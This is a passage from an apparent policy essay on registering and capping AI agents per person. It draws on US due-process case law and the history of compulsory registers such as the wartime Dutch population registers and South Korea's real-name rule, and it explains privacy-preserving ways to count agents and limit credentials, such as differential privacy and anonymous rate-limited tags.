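The best time to correct a mistaken revocation is before it takes effect, and American law gives some support for requiring a review beforehand. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he was likely to be at fault, partly because people may need a licence to earn a living. Ruth would need her entry in a complete registry at least as much. If a government registrar wanted to remove her permanently, she should have a strong claim to notice and a hearing first.

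Courts let officials act first in an emergency and hold the hearing afterwards, and a registrar could describe many revocations as urgent. A good statute would make an emergency suspension expire within days unless a judge extended it, and would let the agent keep paying for rent, heating and medicine during the suspension.

A cap weakens this protection for people who have no place yet. Due process in the United States covers benefits to which a person already has a legitimate claim. Ruth's existing entry would probably qualify. If officials may grant or withhold new places as they see fit, someone waiting for one probably has no such claim and could be refused without a hearing.

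Other precedents limit compulsory registration itself. *Thomas v. Collins* (1945) concerned a Texas law that required paid union organisers to obtain a card before recruiting members. R. J. Thomas, the president of a car workers' union, gave a speech without a card, invited his listeners to join and was convicted of contempt. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction by five votes to four, holding that having to register before making a speech was too great a burden even though officials had no real discretion to refuse the card.

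This would help Ruth if she had to register an agent before it could send her views to her fellow union members. It would help much less with an agent that handles her flights and gas bills, because the Court also said in that case that the state may require reasonable registration from people who go beyond speech and collect money, and most of what agents do involves money or contracts. The government would also argue that Ruth can still speak for herself.

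In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, could withhold the names of its Alabama members from the state. The organisation had shown that members whose names became public had lost jobs and received threats. The precedent would apply to a registrar that asked which union or party an agent worked for, and might apply to one that assembled the same list from check records. It does not protect a person whose agent loses its registration for reasons unrelated to any association.

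Neither case would prevent Congress from capping commercial agents. The constitutional right belongs to Ruth and her union, not to the software, and American courts accept general limits more readily than limits aimed at speech. A rule barring agents from contacting unions would probably fail in court, but a cap that applied equally to every organisation would be much harder to challenge, even if it left her union with too few agents to reach its members.

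## What earlier compulsory registers were used for

Governments have long required people to register themselves and, more recently, their phone numbers, drones and the owners of their companies. The history of these registers shows what officials, criminals and courts did once the records existed, though none of the registers covered AI agents.

### Dutch population registers under occupation

In the 1930s the Netherlands built a population register meant to follow every resident "from cradle to grave". H. W. Methorst, who ran the national statistics office, wrote in 1938 that it would simplify municipal administration and help social research. Germany occupied the country in May 1940. By early 1941 J. L. Lentz, then head of population registration, had adapted the system to create registers of Jews and Roma. In *The Dark Side of Numbers*, Seltzer and Anderson (2001) conclude that these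 registers and the related identity cards played an important role in the arrests that led to the death camps.

In January 1941 the German occupiers of the Netherlands ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register within weeks. About 160,000 people did, and historians know of hardly anyone who refused. Municipal officials copied the answers onto their own population cards and sent the forms to The Hague, where a central inspectorate built a card index for the German agency that chose whom to deport. The index took months to compile, so the German security police told the municipalities to hand over their own lists in the meantime (Croes, 2006, *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*).

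About 73 per cent of Dutch Jews died in the Holocaust, compared with 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. Historians disagree about how much of this gap the registers explain. Seltzer and Anderson report that Jewish refugees living in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that many refugees had avoided registration. Croes found that German Jews had this advantage only in Amsterdam, not nationally. Some held posts on the Jewish Council there, which may have helped them protect others.

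Croes also compared survival in 306 municipalities. In Tilburg 64 per cent of the Jews on the lists survived, and in Winschoten only 12 per cent, although both towns had registered them in the same way. He concludes that registration can't explain the low national rate, and suggests looking at how fiercely the German police and their Dutch helpers hunted people in hiding. Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, also explain the low national rate without mentioning registers. They stress that the German police had sole control of the Dutch deportations and used deception to discourage people from hiding, and that organised help came late.

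Croes's conclusion seems too strong. Registration that was the same in every Dutch town can't explain why Tilburg differed from Winschoten, but it could have raised the death rate in both towns compared with places that kept poorer records. The historian Johan Blom, whom Croes criticises, gave great weight to the nearly complete registration and the hard-to-forge identity cards for roughly this reason. The registers clearly made the deportations easier, but nobody has shown how many more people would have survived if the registers hadn't existed.

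The Dutch resistance and the British resorted to violence to stop the misuse. In March 1943 nine members of the resistance, dressed as police officers, set fire to the Amsterdam register because checks against it could expose the false identity cards that their group made. They destroyed only 15 per cent of the data, according to Anne Frank House's *The Resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam*, but the disorder allowed sympathetic officials to insert false entries. The Nazis shot most of the attackers. In April 1944 British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that held a photograph and signature for every identity card issued. The raid killed 59 employees. According to Anne Frank House's *State Inspectorate of Population Registers*, some of them had been secretly sabotaging the checks.

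In December 1942 the Germans wanted to use the registers to call up Dutch men for work in Germany, but Frederiks, the top civil servant at the interior ministry, forbade it. He thought mayors and officials would not accept it. According to Wynia's Week's *Afrekening met de 'Nederlandse paradox' in de Holocaust*, no registry official had protested against registering the Jews.

### South Korea's real-name rule

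South Korea's parliament created a much narrower register in 2007 to curb libel and abuse online. *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012) reports that several celebrities had killed themselves, allegedly because of malicious comments, and that both main parties supported the law.

Large South Korean websites had to verify a person's identity before letting her post. Most paid credit-rating agencies to check details such as her name and resident registration number, which every Korean citizen has. Other users saw only her nickname, but the site had to keep her identity data until six months after her post came down. Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023) describes how investigators could request this data. The rule covered 35 websites in 2007 and 153 in 2009, after the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users.

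In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim measured the law's effect on two political discussion forums by counting posts that contained any of 34 swear words. On the forum where people used nicknames, the share of such posts fell from 5.2 per cent in the 60 days before the law to 3.7 per cent in the 60 days after. It had risen slightly over the same weeks of the previous year. The law made no clear difference on the other forum, which already displayed real names.

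Cho and Kim's six-month figures are harder to interpret. The share of posts with swear words fell from 5.6 to 3.3 per cent, but the monthly number of such posts rose from 1,025 to 1,351 because the total number of posts more than doubled. A presidential election during those months may have attracted both calmer newcomers and angrier regulars. When Cho and Kim followed individuals, they found that people who had posted only once in the month before the law swore less afterwards, while the heaviest posters swore more.

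Other researchers found less benefit. Poynter (2012) cites a study by the Korean regulator in which malicious comments fell by 0.9 per cent. Woo, Nah and Choi (2010), in *An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system*, found that fewer people posted after the rule took effect and that users deleted more of what they wrote. But their data cover only the ten days before and the ten days after the change, and Cho and Kim saw no lasting fall in participation. Identity checks may work better where people give factual advice. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compares two Chinese investment platforms that introduced real-name checks at different times, and finds that the checks improved the quality of posts.

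In July 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from SK Communications, which ran the Nate portal and the social network Cyworld in South Korea, a country of some 50 million people. The stolen data included names, phone numbers and encrypted resident registration numbers. Critics blamed the real-name rule for making such databases necessary, which is only partly fair. Most large Korean sites had checked identities at sign-up before the law required it, but the law stopped them from abandoning the practice.

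Users could also avoid the rule by switching to a service or country setting it didn't cover. YouTube turned off uploads for its Korean setting in 2009 instead of checking names, and people who switched to another country's setting could keep uploading. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012) lists Facebook and Twitter as exempt, while Korean competitors had to comply.

All eight judges of South Korea's Constitutional Court struck down the rule on August 23, 2012. They accepted that preventing abuse was a legitimate aim but found that the rule restricted anonymous speech and people's control of their own data (Constitutional Court of Korea, *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2*, English translation, 2023). Global Voices reported in *South Korea* (2012) that their reasons included that illegal posts had not fallen sharply and that users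 had moved to foreign sites.

The same court struck down real-name checks for election comments on news sites in *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021). Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* reports that in December 2022 the court upheld such checks, by five votes to four, for message boards run by public bodies. A court that rejects a general duty to register may therefore accept one that applies only when people deal with the state.

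### SIM cards and Mexico's repeated attempts

Many countries require people to register the SIM card that connects a phone to a mobile network. The usual purpose is to help police trace kidnappers, extortionists and fraudsters. In 2016 the GSMA, which represents mobile operators, said there was no empirical evidence that compulsory registration directly reduced crime. Operators pay much of the cost of registration, which gives them a reason to say this, but governments have published little evidence to the contrary. Criminals can evade registration with a stolen phone, a foreign SIM or one they paid a stranger to register. Registration has had useful side effects, especially where people without bank accounts use a verified phone number to send and receive money.

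Mexico has tried three times to create a register of phone users. It opened the first, a central register, in 2009 and repealed it three years later, after an official assessment found that it had not helped to prevent or solve crimes. Newspapers had by then reported that the data were for sale. In 2021 Congress ordered a new register that would include biometric data such as fingerprints, but the Supreme Court struck it down in April 2022, before it began operating.

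The current scheme began on January 9, 2026. Mexico Business News' *CRT Issues Rules for Linking Mobile Lines to CURP, Photo ID* (2026) reports that the regulator aims to end the anonymity that helps people commit crimes by phone. This time the operators hold the records. They say they keep only basic details, such as the customer's name, number and type of identity document, and no extra biometrics, according to Particle News' *Mexico Sets Jan. 9 Start for Mandatory Mobile Line Linking*.

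An unregistered line can reach only emergency services and the operator, a penalty that resembles revocation in an agent registry. The government set a deadline at the end of June, then changed the timetable five days before it. Mexperience explains that contract customers no longer have to register, while prepaid customers have until a date between August 15 and December 31 that depends on the last digit of their number. A government may be reluctant to cut off millions of phones when many people miss a deadline at once. That reluctance gives some protection against mass disconnection, but it doesn't protect an individual whose line an official wants to cut.

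Some countries also limit how many SIM cards one person may have, which makes their SIM registers the closest existing parallel to a cap on agents per principal. India allows most people nine. Fraudsters evaded the limit by registering cards under other people's names, so the government began using facial recognition to search customers' photographs for the same face under several names. By 2023, operators had disconnected millions of numbers as a result. The search also processed the faces of hundreds of millions of customers, most of whom had presumably obeyed the rule. A registrar trying to stop Ruth from enrolling twice might use the same method.

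### Drones and their owners

American drone registration comes closest to agent registration because it ties machines that act at a distance to the people responsible for them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has registered small drones since December 2015. A hobbyist gets one registration number for all her drones, while a commercial operator registers each drone separately. Neither faces a limit on how many drones they can have.

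In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the FAA had no authority to register hobbyists' drones, because Congress had forbidden new rules for model aircraft. Congress restored the requirement within months. A legislature can override a ruling this way when the ruling rests on a statute rather than the Constitution.

The FAA then added Remote ID, which requires most drones that weigh more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) to continuously broadcast a serial number, their position and speed, and the location of the control station or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can read the broadcast. According to Midpage's *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson*, the FAA keeps the owner's name and may disclose it only for purposes such as safety and law enforcement. A hostile neighbour may still learn where a pilot is standing, even though the broadcast doesn't include her name.

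Drone user Tyler Brennan and a drone retailer argued that Remote ID amounted to tracking people without a warrant. The D.C. Circuit rejected their challenge in *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* in July 2022, reasoning that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the location of a drone flying outdoors. Because Brennan had challenged the rule as a whole, a pilot whom the government tracked for months could still bring her own case. The reasoning would also transfer poorly to agents, because passers-by can see a drone overhead but can't see Ruth's agent write to a clinic.

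Compliance is hard to measure because an owner who skips registration and turns off the Remote ID broadcast appears in neither the FAA's published count of registered drones nor the broadcast data. *Brennan v. Dickson* (2023), a law review comment, records that drone operators had until September 2023 to comply with Remote ID. The FAA then held off enforcement for another six months. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office found that many police forces knew little about Remote ID and that the FAA had not finished a system to let them look up owners quickly. Reports of serious misuse are also scarce, perhaps partly because the system has been used so little, but several limits help too. The broadcast is short-range, ordinary receivers can't connect it to a name, and *D.C. Circuit Upholds Drone Remote ID Rule* notes that people may fly drones without it at approved sites.

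### Who owns a company

Registers of company ownership record who ultimately owns or controls a firm, to make it harder to hide stolen or untaxed money behind shell companies. A typical entry contains an owner's name, month and year of birth, country of residence and share of the company. In 2018 the European Union required member states to let anyone see these entries. In 2021, for example, reporters from several countries used this access to search Luxembourg's register and find out who owned or controlled tens of thousands of companies there.

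A businessman known in the court papers as WM argued that publication exposed him and his family to kidnapping and extortion. On November 22, 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule on general public access. It found that publishing the data to an unlimited audience interfered seriously with privacy and went beyond what fighting money laundering strictly required. Authorities kept their access, but several countries closed their registers to the public within days, which also shut out reporters. A 2024 directive gave journalists and campaign groups a way to regain access.

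That ruling complicates the A-corps proposal from Arbel and colleagues, who want owners to disclose their names. A European version might have to hide Ruth's name from the airline and show it only to people with a recognised reason to see it.

The United States retreated much further. Starting in 2024, the Corporate Transparency Act required companies to report their owners to the Treasury, for a database closed to the public. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, mainly to spare small businesses the burden. By its estimates, coverage fell from about 32 million companies to about 12,000. A registrar that limited the number of agents per principal would need the kind of ownership records that the Treasury has largely stopped collecting.

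### Which designs went with misuse

| Register | Most sensitive data | Who held it | Use beyond the stated purpose | What courts did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch population registers | Religion, then Jewish descent | Municipalities, with central copies | Deportation | Offered no protection during the occupation |
| South Korean real-name rule | Identity numbers linked to opinions | Websites and credit agencies | Theft by hackers | Struck it down after five years |
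| Mexican phone registers | Identity numbers, and biometrics in the 2021 plan | The state in 2009, operators in 2026 | Reported sale of the 2009 data | Stopped the 2021 plan before it began |
| US drone registration and Remote ID | Pilots' locations and owners' names | The FAA, apart from the open broadcast | No well-known case | Upheld Remote ID |
| EU company ownership registers | Names and shareholdings | National registers | Little documented, though owners feared extortion | Ended general public access |

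Sensitive fields made the worst misuse of registers more harmful, and the Dutch removed religion from theirs after the war. Leaving it out earlier might have slowed the occupiers, but they could still have ordered people to declare their grandparents' religion. Seltzer and Anderson add that nobody can know in advance which field will become dangerous, since persecutors have sometimes targeted city dwellers or people who could read. In an agent registry, records of checks could reveal such traits even without a field for them.

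Storing records in many places did not keep them safe. Many separate companies held Korean identity data, and hackers took 35 million people's details from one of them. Dutch towns held their own records and handed them over when ordered. The central file in The Hague let police check any identity card quickly. A national agent registry would make such fast checks possible from the start, and they would be automatic.

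Information without names can be enough to harm people. After the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Census Bureau gave the army maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, and sent a senior expert to help with their evacuation and internment. In 2001, Seltzer and Anderson found no definitive evidence that the bureau had also released names. The bureau's director had been willing to let officials check confidential records before Congress suspended the confidentiality rules in 1942. A registrar that published only the number of agents per neighbourhood would probably do little harm, but counts broken down by language or nationality could help someone plan a raid.

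Courts limited several of these registers, though often late. Korean websites had collected identity data for five years before judges ruled. Mexican judges stopped a register before it held any data, which is a good reason to allow legal challenges before an agent registry opens. No court could have stopped the German occupiers, and in wartime America Congress itself removed the legal protection.

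### What notorious cases can and can't teach

Seltzer and Anderson list ten cases in which population data contributed to grave abuses, or in which officials tried to expand their records when abuse was likely. They started from known atrocities and looked for registers, so their list can't show how often registers lead to atrocities. They say their cases may not be representative. The selection of the five registers compared here has a similar bias, since most became well known through a war, a data theft or a lawsuit.

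Most compulsory registers have probably had routine uses. Sweden and Denmark, for example, have kept population registers for generations and use them mainly for taxes, elections and health care. Population records have also helped the victims of abuses. Prosecutors used them at the trials of Nazi war criminals, and later at the tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia.

The historical record may also understate misuse. Seltzer and Anderson complain of a "widespread silence" among statisticians about past misuse, and list about a dozen places where nobody had properly investigated it, including South Africa under apartheid. Historians rarely learn of smaller abuses, such as an official looking up a former wife's address.

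Even a low annual risk adds up, because registers tend to last. Suppose a country has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of coming under a government that would seriously abuse its agent registry. The chance of this happening at least once in 40 years is about 18 per cent. The 0.5 per cent is only an illustration, and a stable democracy may well face a lower risk, but a registry's designers can't choose who will run it 40 years later. Methorst published his article about the Dutch register two years before the German invasion. The Netherlands still has a population register, and Seltzer and Anderson report that the authorities deliberately keep it decentralised.

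## Counting agents without identifying their owners

A cap on agents may not require names, which appeared on every card in the wartime Dutch registers. Model providers could report how many agents are running without revealing whose they are. Cryptographic methods can also limit each person to a fixed number of uses of a service without identifying anyone. These approaches could keep most of Ruth's dealings out of the registrar's files, though they count something slightly different from the number of agents she has running.

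### Measuring the total with noisy reports

A government that wants to know how many agents are running at noon could have each model provider report its own count, but exact counts can reveal information about individual users. If a small provider reports 4,112 agents on Monday and 4,117 on Tuesday, a neighbour who knows that the only change was Ruth joining can work out that she runs five.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding a random number, or noise, to each figure before the provider releases it. The provider sets a maximum number of agents that one person can add to the count, say 20, and a privacy parameter, ε, that limits how much one person's data can change the odds of any published result. With ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with Ruth's agents in the data as without them, or the reverse. Noise from a Laplace distribution, in which small errors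 are more likely than large ones, meets this limit if its scale is the maximum divided by ε, or 20 ÷ 1 = 20. Its standard deviation is then 20 × √2, or about 28.

An error of 28 is negligible in a count of millions. If ten providers each added their own noise, the standard deviation of the national total would be only about 90. Frequent reports need more noise, because anyone could cancel most of the noise by averaging many reports. To keep ε at 1 over a year of daily reports, a provider would need 365 times as much noise, giving a standard deviation of about 10,300, or 0.004 per cent of 250 million.

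The limit of 20 agents per person causes more trouble, because the provider has to count anyone with more than 20 agents as having exactly 20. A law firm with 3,000 agents would be counted as having 20, so the total would leave out most of the agents run by large users, who probably matter most for displacement. Raising the limit to 100,000 per customer would fix most of this, and the noise would still have a standard deviation of only about 141,000, or 0.06 per cent of 250 million. But that much noise would hide the true figure for any single town.

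Hadfield and colleagues propose "model deployment cards", in which AI companies would publish figures on how their models behave after release, perhaps every quarter. The suggested contents include statistics on what people use the models for, and a noisy count of agents could be added. The count would leave out agents on private computers, and it might include an agent twice if it used two companies' models.

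Differential privacy protects individuals, not groups, so the noise it adds would not make it safe to publish local counts broken down by language or nationality.

A government can't use a noisy total to enforce a quota on each person, because the noise is added to hide individual contributions. The published figure looks almost the same whether Ruth runs five agents or twenty. If the total came to 260 million under a national cap of 250 million, the government would know the country was over the limit but not whose agents to stop.

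### Tokens the registrar can't recognise

If Ruth is limited to five agents, someone has to refuse her sixth. The pseudonyms that Hadfield and colleagues favour would allow this, but the registry could trace each one back to her. An anonymous credential proves that its holder is entitled to something without revealing who the holder is. The cryptographer David Chaum described the idea in 1985, according to Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025), which proposes using such credentials to limit AI agents. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, often has to block everything from a suspicious source. If the source is an AI platform, this also blocks all the platform's honest users.

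The simplest version relies on blind signatures. Ruth's device generates a random number, disguises it mathematically and sends it to the registrar, which signs the disguised number. Her device then removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on the original number, which the registrar has never seen. The registrar could sign five of these tokens a day for every enrolled person. An airline would accept a token only if the signature was valid and nobody had used that number before.

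Cloudflare finds this too bulky for limiting requests to websites, because each token requires about half a kilobyte of traffic. A cap on agents would need far fewer tokens. Five a day for 50 million people comes to about 125 gigabytes a day, which is very little for a whole country. The larger problems are that nobody can withdraw a token after issuing it and that Ruth has to keep returning for new ones. Each return would show the registrar that she was still using agents and give it a chance to refuse her.

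The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, is discussing two newer designs. With Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), a user gets one credential and derives up to a fixed number of unlinkable tokens from it. With Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), the credential has a hidden counter. Each time the user spends from the credential, the server replaces it with a new one whose counter is lower, so she can't use it in two places at once.

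Both designs currently require whoever checks a credential to hold the issuer's private key. That suits Cloudflare, which can both issue and check credentials. In a national registry, every airline and bank would need the key that creates credentials, and one dishonest employee could use it to create an unlimited number and get around the cap. Cloudflare notes that versions anyone can check are possible but less efficient.

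### Three slots and a fourth agent

*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) describes an older design that lets businesses check credentials without being able to create them. Its examples include sensors in cars and licences for online games. A sensor should be able to report road conditions anonymously, but not to flood the system with false reports. A million people should not be able to play on one game licence, which is close to the problem of copied agents.

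Adapted to a registry, their scheme begins when Ruth enrols. She has a secret key and a matching public key, *pk*, which the registrar files beside her name. Her device and the registrar then jointly generate a second secret, *s*, which the registrar never learns. The registrar signs both secrets without seeing them. Ruth needs to enrol only once, because *s* can generate all the tags she will ever need.

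A tag is the output of a pseudorandom function, a formula that always gives the same output for the same input, but whose outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know *s*. For time period *t* and slot *i*, the tag is

S = f_s(0, t, i)

where *i* runs from 0 to *n* − 1 and *n* is the number of slots per period. The 0 at the front just separates these tags from other values that Ruth's device computes with the same function.

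Ruth's agent sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the recipient verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. This proof shows that the sender computed the tag correctly from a secret signed by the registrar, for today's period and for a slot within the range. It doesn't reveal *s*, the slot or her identity.

With a cap of three, Ruth's slots are 0, 1 and 2. The tags below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

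| Agent on Tuesday | Slot | Tag | What the airline does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household agent | 0 | 7c41 | Accepts a new tag |
| Flight search | 1 | e09a | Accepts a new tag |
| Hotel search | 2 | 35d8 | Accepts a new tag |
| Passport check | 0 again | 7c41 | Refuses a repeated tag |

The fourth agent can't use slot 3, because the proof would fail. On Wednesday *t* changes, and Ruth gets three new tags that nobody can connect with Tuesday's. If several businesses accept tags, they need a shared list of used tags. But the list contains only random-looking numbers, and they can delete it when the period ends.

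### How a repeated tag can expose a cheat

Refusing repeats works when every business can check the common list immediately. If some can't, Ruth might use one slot at two businesses before either finds out. Camenisch and colleagues therefore add a second value that reveals her public key if and only if she uses a slot twice.

Each business picks a fresh random number, R, and Ruth's agent returns

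E = pk × f^R

where f stands for f_s(1, t, i), another pseudorandom value for the same slot. The proof also covers E, so she can't send a false one. From E alone nobody can work out *pk*, because f is unknown too. But suppose she uses the slot again at a business that has picked R′. The two businesses now hold

E = pk × f^R and E′ = pk × f^R′

Dividing one by the other removes *pk*:

E ÷ E′ = f^(R − R′)

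They know R and R′, so they can solve for f and then for *pk*:

f = (E ÷ E′)^(1 ÷ (R − R′))

pk = E ÷ f^R

For example, let pk = 5 and f = 2, with R = 3 and R′ = 5. The first use gives E = 5 × 2³ = 40 and the second gives E′ = 5 × 2⁵ = 160. The ratio E/E′ is ¼, or 2⁻², and R − R′ is −2, so f = 2 and pk = 40 ÷ 2³ = 5. The registrar then looks up whose public key that is. The first value alone would not be enough, because 40 could equally have come from pk = 40 and f = 1. The real scheme follows the same steps with enormous numbers and remainder-based arithmetic.

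If R and R′ were equal, E and E′ would be equal too and would reveal nothing. A business could therefore help Ruth cheat by reusing an old R, or by not reporting her tag.

An honest user can also repeat a tag by accident. Suppose Ruth's agent crashes and she restores it from a backup made that morning. The restored agent has no record of using slot 0, so it uses the slot again and exposes her. Camenisch and colleagues offer "glitch protection", which tolerates a set number of repeats per monitoring period, perhaps a year. Repeats within that limit can be linked to one another but not to Ruth, and one more reveals her key. An agent registry would almost certainly need this feature, since people routinely restore software from backups.

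If a dishonest business persuaded Ruth's agent on Wednesday that it was still Tuesday, the agent might reuse a Tuesday tag and give her away. Her device should therefore not produce tags for a period that has ended.

The scheme needs little enough computation to be practical. Its slowest step is exponentiation, and Camenisch and colleagues find that a user needs 35 exponentiations to show a tag and the business needs 20 to check it. An earlier design by Damgård, Dupont and Pedersen allowed only one use per period and needed more than 1,400 exponentiations at the lowest security setting that Camenisch and colleagues consider reasonable.

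Some optional features would worry Ruth more. One lets the registrar recover every tag a cheat has ever used, so a single violation could expose years of dealings. Camenisch and colleagues also note that standard techniques could add a trustee who could unmask anyone. This would require a few more exponentiations per use, and a later government could present the change as a small technical update.

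Anonymity doesn't stop the registrar from cutting Ruth off, either. In an extension of the scheme, the registrar stores revocation data when she enrols and can later use it to make her proofs fail. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft standard built on ARC, doesn't support lists of banned users and treats controls that rely on knowing the abuser's identity as incompatible with anonymity. But ACT does allow revocation, which Cloudflare Research's *ACT Demo* describes as setting the token's credit to zero. A legislature that feared political revocation more than rogue agents could choose a design without revocation and let credentials expire after a few weeks.

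### Why a limit on tags is not a limit on agents

All these schemes limit how often Ruth authenticates in a period, not how many copies of her agent are running. Her household agent could use one slot to deal with the airline and pass the results to ten helpers that never show a tag to anyone. Eleven copies could also take turns using three slots. Damgård and colleagues called their version of the problem "unclonable group identification", but a clone can be detected only when it and the original use the same slot in the same period.

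What the limit restricts depends on the length of the period. With daily slots, three agents that each run for a minute use up Ruth's allowance, even if no two run at once. Hourly slots would track the number of running agents more closely, but 250 million agents would then produce 6 billion tags a day.

Sub-agents make the choice harder. If each of Ruth's ten helpers had to show a tag, she would need either a much larger daily allowance or periods of a few minutes. The helpers could still start without delay, because her device computes tags without waiting for the registrar.

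An accurate count also conflicts with privacy. If the household agent shows Tuesday's tag to the clinic, the law firm and the bank, they can link its visits. If it uses a new slot for each visit, three errands use up her allowance. Ruth's device could mix the business's name into the formula, so that each business gets different tags. But the limit would then be three agents per business, and she could send three to the airline and three others to the bank. The registrar could instead exchange each slot for a bundle of single-use tokens, but copies of her agents could share the tokens.

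Checks by model providers would get closer to a real cap. Providers could require every running instance to present a fresh tag each hour and stop any that didn't. If three providers shared one list of used tags, Ruth could no longer run a full allowance with each of them. The list would hold only random-looking numbers, whereas ordinary enforcement would require the providers to combine their records of her agents.

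Each provider might still identify her from her payments. To prevent this, *ZK API Usage Credits* outlines a scheme in which a user deposits money and then makes requests that the provider can't link to one another. Anyone who spends more than they deposited reveals their secret key and can lose the deposit.

Even this arrangement depends on providers that sell computing power and have little reason to limit it. A provider could run several jobs as one instance and ask for one tag. Open-weight models on private computers would need no tags until they dealt with a business that asked for one. When an agent stopped, the registrar could free its slot for another, but it couldn't tell whether a copy of the first was still running elsewhere.

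### Tying the secret to a chip

A hardware-bound key might stop copies from sharing an allowance. A chip creates the secret and never releases it, so someone who copies the agent's files doesn't get it. Many phones and bank cards already contain such chips. If Ruth's *s* were in one, a copy on another computer could not produce tags by itself.

It could still send a request to the chip over the internet. To prevent that, the chip would have to check which software sent the request. In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about the program it is running. A bank could accept only agents whose signed statement shows a program that allows one copy at a time. Xia and colleagues list attestation among the proofs that can accompany an agent's transaction, along with purely mathematical ones.

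Unlike the mathematical proofs, attestation requires trust in the manufacturer, which decides which chips count as genuine. It could refuse to certify chips for a particular country, or withdraw its approval from an old model and disable the agents of everyone who couldn't afford a new one. If it secretly kept copies of the keys, it could impersonate its customers. If each chip had its own certificate, the certificate would work as a serial number and make Ruth's visits linkable again, but manufacturers can avoid this by giving thousands of chips the same certificate.

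Attestation would also require agents to run on approved hardware, which would exclude many home computers. In a data centre, one processor may serve hundreds of people at once, so chips are no better a unit for counting agents than processes are. Hardware-bound keys are probably worth using to protect Ruth's secret from thieves, but using them to enforce a cap would give a few chip companies much of the power that people feared the registrar would have.

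### Borrowed slots, timing and companies

People who don't want agents could sell their slots. A seller could keep her secret key on her phone and let the phone answer requests from the buyer's agents, and businesses would see valid proofs. She would avoid the risk of handing over the key, which would let the buyer use all her slots and expose her by using one twice. A chip wouldn't stop her from selling this way, because the genuine chip would be producing the tags.

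Such sales would change who has the agents without raising the national total, because each slot would still admit only one agent at a time. In a country of 50 million people, if one person in five sold all five slots, companies could gain 50 million agents while the cap still appeared to hold. That would defeat a cap meant to spread agents evenly, but not one meant only to limit their number. With named entries, the registrar could look for one company buying from thousands of people, but unlinkable tags would hide that pattern.

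Timing can undo some of the anonymity. Camenisch and colleagues prove that even a registrar that colludes with businesses learns nothing about an honest user's tags, except from outside information. In practice, such information may be plentiful. If two tags arrive from the same internet address a second apart, they probably came from the same person. With blind tokens, someone who collects five at 08:04 may well be the person who spends one at 08:05. Ruth's device could collect tokens overnight and send its messages through a relay that hides the address, though this would add some delay.

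An anonymous credential mainly prevents Ruth's checks with the airline, the clinic and the union from being collected in one central file. It can't hide her from a business she has to identify herself to, such as the airline, which needs a name for the ticket.

Companies don't fit these schemes well. A registrar can compare faces to check that it hasn't enrolled the same person twice, but it can't do this for companies, and one owner can found fifty companies. The number of slots can also identify a company, because a business checking a proof needs to know *n*. If only one hospital in the country has 20,000 slots, that number reveals which hospital made the proof. The registrar could instead give the hospital 4,000 ordinary credentials with five slots each.

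It may be simpler to leave companies out of the anonymous scheme. Inspectors could count a firm's agents openly, as tax inspectors examine its accounts, while individuals used unlinkable tags. The firm would lose some commercial secrecy, but a cap would mostly affect large employers, and Ruth has more to fear from exposure than a hospital does.

### One credential per person

A cap on agents per person works only if nobody can enrol twice. Otherwise, one person could get around it by registering under several identities, which is known as a Sybil attack. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) examines digital credentials that show a website it is dealing with a real person without showing which one. An agent registry could require such a credential for enrolment. An issuer would check once that an applicant was a person it hadn't already enrolled, and the slots for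 that person's agents would then derive from the credential.

The best-known system of this kind is World ID, which verifies people by scanning their eyes. IPTF, an Ethereum privacy group, lists more than 25 million World ID registrations. IPTF also mentions ZKPassport, which reads the chip in a passport from any of more than 120 countries and proves facts about the holder without revealing the document. But Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up. Its 25 million registrations fall far short of the near-total coverage a complete registry needs.

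World has already tested a limit on what people can get through their agents, using its AgentKit software, which links agents to a verified human. In a demonstration, it offered 500 hats at one per person. Buyers in the United States, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom claimed them all, and Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans behind AI* reports that creating extra agents did not bring anyone extra hats. The limit applied only to purchases, so a buyer could still have used a thousand agents to look for the shop.

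AgentKit is also less private than the slots of Camenisch and colleagues. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* describes how the search company counts free searches. The agent signs a request with its digital wallet, and Exa looks up the wallet in a blockchain register called AgentBook, which returns an anonymous number for the human behind it. Browserbase, which rents web browsers to agents, uses the same register. If both companies get the same number for Ruth, they could combine their records of her, and a few dealings known to be hers might be enough to link the records to her name.

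Banks may become the next users. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World has launched tools for banks that combine biometric checks, cryptographic credentials and verification of agents, with the stated aim of preventing fraud. Banks are among the hardest businesses to avoid, so their adoption would do more than hats or free searches to make such a credential compulsory in practice.

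### Buterin's objection to a fixed number

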